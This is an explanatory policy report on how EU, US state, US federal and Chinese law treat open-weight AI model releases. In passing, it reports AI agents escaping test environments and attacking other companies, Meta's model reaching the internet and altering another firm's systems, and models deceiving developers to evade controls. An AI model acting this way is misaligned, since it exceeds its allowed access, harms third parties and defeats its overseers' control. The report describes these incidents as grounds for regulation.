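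inno3's *Open Source and AI* argues that the Act invites "open washing", in which companies call a model open despite restricting its use or withholding what others need to reproduce it. The French consultancy gives Meta's Llama as an example. The Commission's licence conditions largely answer the first part of this criticism, since a model with commercial restrictions loses the exemption. They don't answer the second, because a developer can qualify without releasing its training data or code. The required data summary tells outsiders something about the data but does not let them rebuild the model. The guidelines also determine only who gets the exemption, so a company that fails the test can probably go on calling its model "open" in its advertising.

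inno3 also calls the Act's exclusion for open-source AI "largely formal", because the copyright policy and data summary remain. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* is more positive about the exemptions but warns that they "are not blank cheques". The European Commission replies that its one-third rule spares the vast majority of developers who build on existing models, and that those who do exceed it need to document only their changes.

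This reply is persuasive for people who fine-tune models but doesn't help a small group that trains its own. Such a group would need roughly $280,000 of computing to reach 10^23 operations, assuming chips that cost $4 an hour and sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Summarising the training data should cost far less. But a volunteer project running on donated computers may have no money for a copyright lawyer, and it could be fined up to €15 million however small its income. The Commission can consider a developer's circumstances when it sets a fine, so a volunteer project that left out a document seems unlikely to be fined anywhere near the maximum.

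## What do US state laws require of open-weight developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the developers of the largest models. Only California's is in force, and few if any open-weight models are large enough for it to cover. A separate California law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio applies to much smaller developers, and in 2026 it caused a dispute over whether a state can make a developer revoke an open licence.

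### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have gone further than any state law since. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers, before training, to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Developers also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model or its derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

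Developers of open models had two main objections. Early drafts seemed to extend the shutdown duty to every copy and derivative, but developers cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. The bill also made developers responsible for what other people did to their models.

Legislators amended the bill several times in response. They limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls. They also shifted responsibility for a fine-tuned version of a covered model from the original developer to whoever fine-tuned it, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used enough computing power. Finally, they replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".

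These changes made it possible to comply with the shutdown duty. But the original developer still had to plan for cheap modifications, and reasonable care was hard to define because no known safeguard survives determined fine-tuning. Supporters could reply that only the original developer can act before release, and that hostile testing like OpenAI's later work on gpt-oss would be good evidence of care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court will decide what reasonable care required under it.

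According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His stated reason had little to do with openness.

### Three laws with the same threshold

California's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, mostly requires developers to disclose their safety practices. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

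New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois then used the same template for SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, but added a requirement for outside audits.

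| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
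| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", though a draft bill in Congress would suspend state laws on model development for three years.

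None of the three laws has a general exemption for open-source models like the EU's. Low-risk open models escape because they are too small. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and well-known open models fall far short of it:

| Open-weight model | Estimated training compute | Share of the state threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |
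| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% |

A developer training a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek used. These estimates may be somewhat low because they mostly cover the main training run, while SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer. They would have to be very wrong to change the result for any model except Llama.

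At least in California, these duties also don't apply to people who modify an open model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. If a student spends an afternoon fine-tuning a huge model, the computing power used to train the original doesn't count toward the student's total.

These laws exempt small models regardless of risk, a common weakness of compute thresholds. None of the three would require anything of DeepSeek for V4-Pro, despite the model's hacking ability, or of the developer of an image model that people use to make fake sexual pictures.

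### What a large open-weight developer must do

SB 53 counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. A company with more than $500 million in revenue that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold therefore has the same duties as one that offers such a model through a hosted service.

The company must first publish a safety framework setting out its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its measures against that risk, how it secures its weights and who makes decisions. It must review the framework every year. By the time it releases the model, it must also publish a transparency report covering intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and the role of outsiders in those assessments, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The state can penalise the company for breaking its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds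 and the tests, so the law doesn't stop it from setting a lenient threshold and then meeting it.

This arrangement suits open-weight developers fairly well. A company can focus its framework on hostile fine-tuning and staged release, and it does not have to promise monitoring or recall that it could not carry out. The framework could also barely mention modified versions, but the risk assessment would then be poor evidence of the risks of an open release.

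SB 53 also contains a form of marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore excuse a dangerous answer by showing that textbooks or websites contain the same information, but not by showing that a rival's open model gives the same answer. This partly prevents developers from using each release as the baseline for the next.

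After release, the company must report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In California, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A developer could learn of the harm from the news, but would rarely learn of deception that happened on a private machine.

Illinois's audit requirement may add the most. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance, including whether they have followed their own frameworks. California is also preparing for audits. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, but neither law requires developers covered by SB 53 to undergo an audit.

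California places lighter duties on frontier developers with less revenue, which helps small companies with large models. These developers must publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents, but they do not need a framework.

California may soon require much more. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other companies, Newsom asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown.

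These proposals are not law. If the legislature applied the standards to every company, small open developers would lose the protection they now get from the compute threshold. A power to order shutdowns would raise the same problem as in 2024 for copies that other people already hold.

### The fight over marking and open licences

The California AI Transparency Act does reach ordinary open models. The legislature passed it in 2024 and it took effect in August 2026. In its original form it applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users that was publicly accessible in California. Such a provider had to:

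- embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in images, video and audio, identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation;
- let users add a visible label;
- offer a free tool for checking whether its system had made a given file.

The Act doesn't require providers to mark text, so it would not have helped the bank trace its fifty scam messages. It would have mattered if the criminals had cloned a bank manager's voice.

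The licensing rules caused the trouble for open developers. A provider that licensed its system had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. If the provider knew that a licensee had removed it, the provider had to revoke the licence, and the licensee had to stop using the system. A company with a few paying customers under contract can follow these rules. But a developer that releases a model under the Apache 2.0 licence declares its permission perpetual and irrevocable, and anyone can pass the model on under the same terms.

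SB 1000, a bill to amend the Act, made the question more pressing because it removed the million-user threshold. A June 2026 draft kept the duty to cut off licensees and gave providers 72 hours to do it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the draft softened the duty by requiring providers to act only against an "identifiable" licensee and by not requiring them to monitor or investigate what licensees did.

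Microsoft-owned code host GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs jointly asked for changes. They argued that programmers build on open software because nobody can later withdraw permission to use it, and that mandatory revocation would create uncertainty for everyone downstream. They also thought mandatory revocation was unnecessary, since the Act already covers developers who modify a system and deploy it. As an alternative, they pointed to the EU's marking code, which they said lets developers simply tell downstream users about good practice in their documentation.

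The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, took the other side. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, accused the companies of using open source as cover for opposing a law that would cost them money. He made three arguments:

1. The AI systems in wide use are not free software at all, so there is no open licence for the law to break.
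2. Permissive licences such as MIT allow a distributor to add terms, so a company could add the one that California wanted.
3. The GPL, a stricter family of licences that requires changed versions to stay free, already ends when someone breaks its terms. It also covers the case where an outside legal duty conflicts with the licence, by telling the distributor to stop distributing.

Kühn is right about ChatGPT and similar services, but Black Forest Labs has published the weights of one image model, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0. It has not released the training data, and the Software Freedom Conservancy's template letter to legislators says only that none of the companies releases an "end-to-end" system under an open licence. The conflict comes from the wording of the licence, so publishing the data would not change it.

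His second argument works for future releases. A developer could add a revocation clause, but its model would no longer come with the dependable permission that makes people choose Apache or MIT, and the clause would not bind those who already had the model on the old terms. His third argument shows that the GPL has a provision for conflicts with the law, but that provision requires everyone affected to stop sharing the software, which is what the coalition feared.

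However, the coalition overstated the draft's reach. If thousands of people had downloaded a developer's weights anonymously, the developer would have had no identifiable licensee to cut off and no duty to look for one.

Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect at once. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes what replaced compulsory revocation. Suppose a developer publishes an image model and later learns that a particular advertising company has stripped out the marking:

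1. Within 72 hours, the developer must either end the company's permission to use the model or notify it that it is breaking the law and has to report back.
2. Once notified, the company has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the model, including any copies, and to tell the developer which it has done.
3. If the company doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

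The developer can therefore comply by sending an email and, if necessary, a second one to the Attorney General, and it never has to revoke a licence. Even if its licence continues, the company must fix or abandon its version under state law. The coalition did not get everything it wanted, because documentation alone isn't enough once a developer knows of a violation. The developer must also tell licensees about their legal obligations when it licenses the system, which for an open model probably means a notice alongside the weights.

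Morrison Foerster also reports that the final law kept the provision exempting developers from monitoring licensees. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that the June draft left developers to police downstream compliance. The final version still gives them a small role in enforcement, only when they already know who broke the rules.

SB 1000 expanded who must comply by removing the million-user threshold. The law now covers anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative AI system, which may well include a hobbyist who uploads a modified image model. SB 1000 also dropped the visible-label requirement and lets providers send users to someone else's checking tool, which should make compliance cheaper. But the hidden disclosure must now be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", which current marking methods can't achieve once the weights are public.

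The duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible". That phrase could excuse open-weight developers from a standard they can't meet, or it could require them to use the most durable marking available, however weak, and the law doesn't specify which. A small developer has to guess, and faces a penalty of $5,000 a day for each violation if it is wrong.

A 2025 amendment also bars websites that host models from knowingly offering, from January 2027, a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. SB 1000 appears to have left this in place. Hugging Face could respond by asking uploaders to declare that their models comply. It might also remove doubtful models, including harmless ones, because checking each one would cost more.

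### An exemption for open operating systems

California's age-check law creates a similar problem. The Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup, then pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many versions of Linux, the open-source operating system, come from volunteers who run no central accounts and would have to redesign their software.

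In August 2026, the legislature voted unanimously for AB 1856, which excludes these projects from the definition of a provider. According to CyberInsider, the bill then needed only the governor's signature. The exemption covers anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. The bill also clarifies that the duties don't apply to people who only contribute a component.

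Slater thinks this matches duties well to what developers know and control. The match is imperfect because the exemption depends on the licence. A large company could run user accounts for an openly licensed operating system and have all the control that the volunteers lack. SB 1000's licensing rules avoid this problem by basing the duty on what the developer knows about an identifiable licensee, whatever licence the developer chose.

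## Why are open models left out of US federal review, and what would Congress change?

Federal law has no counterpart to California's SB 53. In August 2026 the White House settled the terms of a voluntary pre-release review of the most advanced models, and the review reportedly exempts open-weight models. The administration has not published its reasons, but open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and much of the industry had campaigned against restricting them. Several bills in Congress would add binding rules. One, the FRONTIER Act, would treat publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment.

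### From watching open models to promoting them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA assessed how much risk open releases added beyond that of closed models and older technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It therefore advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for now, but to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

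The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 supported open models much more strongly. Its reasons were that start-ups could build on them without depending on one supplier, and that American open models might become a worldwide standard. It let developers choose between open and closed release. The plan also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, but its support for open models didn't depend on the results, whereas the NTIA had tied the freedom to publish to continued monitoring.

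Officials became more worried about security in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. In June the president signed an executive order on the most serious risks from AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the order as calling for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to test frontier models' hacking ability before release.

### Whom the August review covers

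On 4 August, staff from large technology companies went to the White House to discuss the framework for these reviews. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the review would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. They cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy.

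The White House has no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what counts as "open". The European Commission's guidelines specify which licence terms disqualify a model from exemption, but outsiders don't know whether the US programme has any such test. They also don't know how the programme treats a model that its developer hosts for a month before publishing the weights.

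Reports also differ on whether the exemption covers Chinese models. Hess describes it as covering open models made by US companies. Dahlkamp and colleagues mention no such limit, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thought it seemed to include Chinese models too. The programme would probably never have reviewed Kimi K3, since Moonshot has little reason to volunteer its models for testing by the NSA. The wording would matter more if the administration later restricted Chinese models by other means. Moonshot could then argue that a general exemption for open models implied it would be left alone, an argument that an exemption for American models would not support.

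To explain the exclusion, Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American products, and that the administration wants to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that China wins the technology race. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign originally opposed a suggestion by some officials to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). According to Masnick (2026), Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits; OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic had not signed it by the end of July. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far if it also won them an exemption from safety review.

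The capability-based explanation is reasonable for nearly all open models but weak for the best few. In AISI's July tests, the leading open models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, which the review is supposed to test. A capability threshold would have exempted almost all the same models while still covering the strongest open ones.

MacCarthy's best example is from Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption as reported, Meta could skip the review for Muse Spark 1.2, even though it couldn't withdraw the weights after publishing them.

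### How voluntary is the review?

Ten days after the president signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, says this effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime and criticises the lack of due process for the company.

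A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a review, so calling the framework voluntary is legally accurate but misleading about a large American developer's position. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only" because any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go a little further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But the legal basis for such pressure is uncertain. Bullock describes the powers behind the Fable order as potentially legally questionable, and a company willing to fight in court might win.

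The government has less leverage over a developer of open weights. It could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic hosts the model. With an open model, it would need to act before the weights are published, and exempting open models from review removes the most convenient opportunity to do so.

Other critics want to replace voluntary arrangements altogether. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

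### The White House Accord

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was unveiled the following week (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

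The task force has since set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These commitments bind companies regardless of the kind of model they release, so Meta and Nvidia must hire auditors even though both publish open weights. It is less clear whether the auditors must examine open releases. An auditor of Meta's internal controls could reasonably ask who decides to publish a model's weights and what adversarial testing comes first. The January standards could require such questions, or the August exemption could be repeated in them.

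The Accord imposes no obligations on companies that have not joined, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Thinking Machines, which publish some of the most capable open models. It also does not affect a student who uploads a fine-tuned model.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do with open weights

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and uses the same compute threshold, but it divides developers into three tiers:

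| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on its models and on serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

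Under the bill, developers would not need approval before releasing a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The bill's definitions do not exempt open weights. Like SB 53, they treat publishing weights as deployment. They also give releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model through its website and now wanted to publish the weights could not rely solely on its assessment of the hosted version, made when it could still monitor customers and close accounts. This rule fits staged release well because the developer would have to reassess the risks just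 before it gave up control.

Bullock criticizes California's SB 53 because a developer can comply with a safety framework that has very little in it, and he gives xAI's as an example. The FRONTIER Act might also address this problem, since it would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The department could then require open-weight developers to explain how they test versions that someone has fine-tuned to be dangerous, a subject they could almost ignore under SB 53.

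Under the bill, a model would be acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Developers could therefore count the benefits of openness, such as private use in hospitals, which marginal-risk assessments leave out. The test would also leave much room for dispute, because there is no agreed way to weigh a benefit like medical note-taking against a small chance of a biological attack.

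The licensed organisations that assess the largest developers may end up stricter with open models. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Since a developer can't fix a flaw in every published copy, cautious assessors would have good reason to demand more evidence before an open release.

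As under SB 53, these duties would mostly not apply to people who fine-tune an open model, because they use far too little computing power to count as frontier developers. The original developer would probably have to consider what others could do with its weights, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that deploying the model would materially contribute to. The bill also copies SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information, which a developer could not invoke by pointing to a rival's open model.

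The bill's weakest point for open models is its threshold, which would miss efficient models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, as the state laws do. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if officials became convinced that efficient open models posed a catastrophic risk, they would have to ask Congress to change the law.

### How the other proposals compare

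Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two further bills appeared in the first week of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published in October. The main differences, as Hashim and colleagues and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe them, are in who tests a model and who can stop it:

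| Proposal | Approval before release | Who tests or assesses | Who can stop a dangerous model | Stronger state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not required | Licensed private organisations | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Overridden on frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not required | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Kept |
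| MONITOR Act | Required | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No licence, but models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Not required | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overridden on frontier safety |

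The MONITOR Act's licensing system is the strictest of these for an open release, but it would put the decision before release, the only point where it can be fully effective. A licensing law would need something like the FRONTIER Act's rule on substantial modifications to work for open weights. Otherwise a company could get approval for a hosted model, whose safeguards it controls, and publish the weights afterwards.

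Anthropic's draft would give the government much less power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

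The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

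Anthropic has a serious argument for involving a court, since the government gave it no hearing before the order against Fable 5. But delay is riskier with an open model, because if the developer publishes the weights while a judge considers the case, a ruling for the government comes too late. A law that involves a court could address this by making the developer wait briefly between the evaluator's report and publication.

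Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Would the SAFE AI Act end open releases?

None of the SAFE AI Act provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bans publishing model weights. Their effect on the largest open models would depend on how the government wrote the safety standards and how courts applied the liability rule. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not mention open weights, but it describes the bill as covering frontier AI, so the small models that make up most downloads should be largely unaffected.

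If the standards limited the harm a model could do after someone removed its refusals, developers could release the weights of any model that was not capable of serious harm. A more dangerous model could meet the standards as a hosted service with its safeguards in place, but fail them as an open release. The law would then deliberately block some open releases at the frontier because of the danger they posed. If the standards instead required every developer to monitor use or be able to shut down every copy, no open-weight model could comply, however harmless. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A developer could do that for its own research and hosted service, but not for copies run by other people.

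The liability rule raises a similar problem. Hashim and colleagues describe it as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Criminals who use a downloaded model to write fifty scam messages are getting what they intended, so the rule as described would not make the developer compensate the bank's customers. It fits a case where someone asks an AI agent to test their own website and the agent breaks into another company's systems instead.

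But a downloaded agent may be a derivative whose maker trained away the original's caution. A developer liable for every derivative's mistakes would face costs it could neither estimate nor control, and might well stop publishing weights. Congress could avoid this by making whoever substantially modified the model responsible for the new version, or by holding the original developer liable only for faults already in the weights it released. The same choice arises with Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

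The claim that the SAFE AI Act would end open releases is therefore too strong, although badly written standards could prevent open releases of frontier models. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

### What could pass

All three of the newest bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. As recently as June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discussed a proposal by OpenAI to write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from passing their own.

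Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and in October a deal still seemed far off. For open-weight developers, the design duty could revive the argument over California's vetoed SB 1047 about how much care a company must take with versions of its model that other people make.

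The House has been slow as well. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who sponsored most of the stronger proposals, will then control Congress, but they would have to reintroduce the bills and get them past a president whose own review exempts open models.

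## How does China govern the release of open-weight models?

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and no Chinese law clearly requires them to check a model for dangerous abilities before release. China's binding rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public in China. Draft export controls from October 2026 would cover the release of the most advanced models, but open releases would get a licence automatically.

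### Who publishes the models and why Beijing lets them

Several Chinese companies published flagship models in the summer of 2026. Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 6 July. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) describes the model as trained entirely on domestic hardware. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3 on 27 July. Lv (2026) reported in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that on 13 August Alibaba released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model and DeepSeek launched the official version of V4-Pro. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 two weeks later.

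Chinese open-weight models are used worldwide. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, give several reasons why the Chinese government allows releases that nobody can reverse, despite its concern with control. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and outside programmers improve open models for free. Domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

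The companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. A Z.AI executive said that American customers would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Z.AI had to make its models open to enter that market. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed.

### Binding rules that start with a public service

China's main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Özcan and colleagues write that it applies to both open and closed models. It doesn't exempt open models, but publishing a model doesn't seem to trigger it. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering such a service.

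The measures therefore appear not to apply to a developer that only uploads weights, but they do apply to a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights, even if it had no part in training the model. That company must act against illegal content. If its service could influence public opinion, it must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* suggests that multinationals limit their public-facing obligations in China by supplying AI to other businesses, an approach that relies on the same distinction.

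Most of the large developers also run chatbots in China, so they must meet these duties for the hosted versions. But Özcan and colleagues note that the measures concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. A model could therefore satisfy them and still be very good at hacking.

The labelling rules in force since September 2025 also apply to online services. A service must put a visible label on AI-generated content that people could mistake for real, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The rules forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so. That ban would be hard to apply to a developer who publishes the weights of a model that generates content without labels.

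It is less clear whether China's older rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetically generated content, cover developers of open-weight models. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted these 2022 rules among China's three most concrete and impactful regulations on algorithms and AI. They put some duties, such as managing training data, on "technical supporters" of a service as well as on the company that runs it. The developer of an open image model might count as a technical supporter of a face-swapping app built with it, even if the developer doesn't know that the app exists.

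China has no comprehensive AI law. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared.

### What the guidance asks for

Conventus Law lists the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 alongside binding Chinese regulations, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote the similarly named Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a separate document that Z.AI and Concordia AI adapted for open models.

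Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, recommends that open-source developers work more closely with open-source communities to strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and clarify who has which security obligations. Developers can do all of this without controlling the copies people download. But the recommendations are not binding, so they do not prevent a developer from publishing its weights with a nearly empty model card.

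Some Chinese legal scholars want binding rules that depend on how sensitive a model is. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would file it with a regulator.
2. Frontier technology would go through a security assessment and export controls.
3. Developers would in principle not open core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled group.

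The first tier would make filing mandatory for low-risk models. Filing is a light burden, but EU and Californian law now impose no safety duty for most small open models.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapon components, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the second criterion would bar developers from publishing nearly every strong coding model, including those that defenders use to find and repair flaws.

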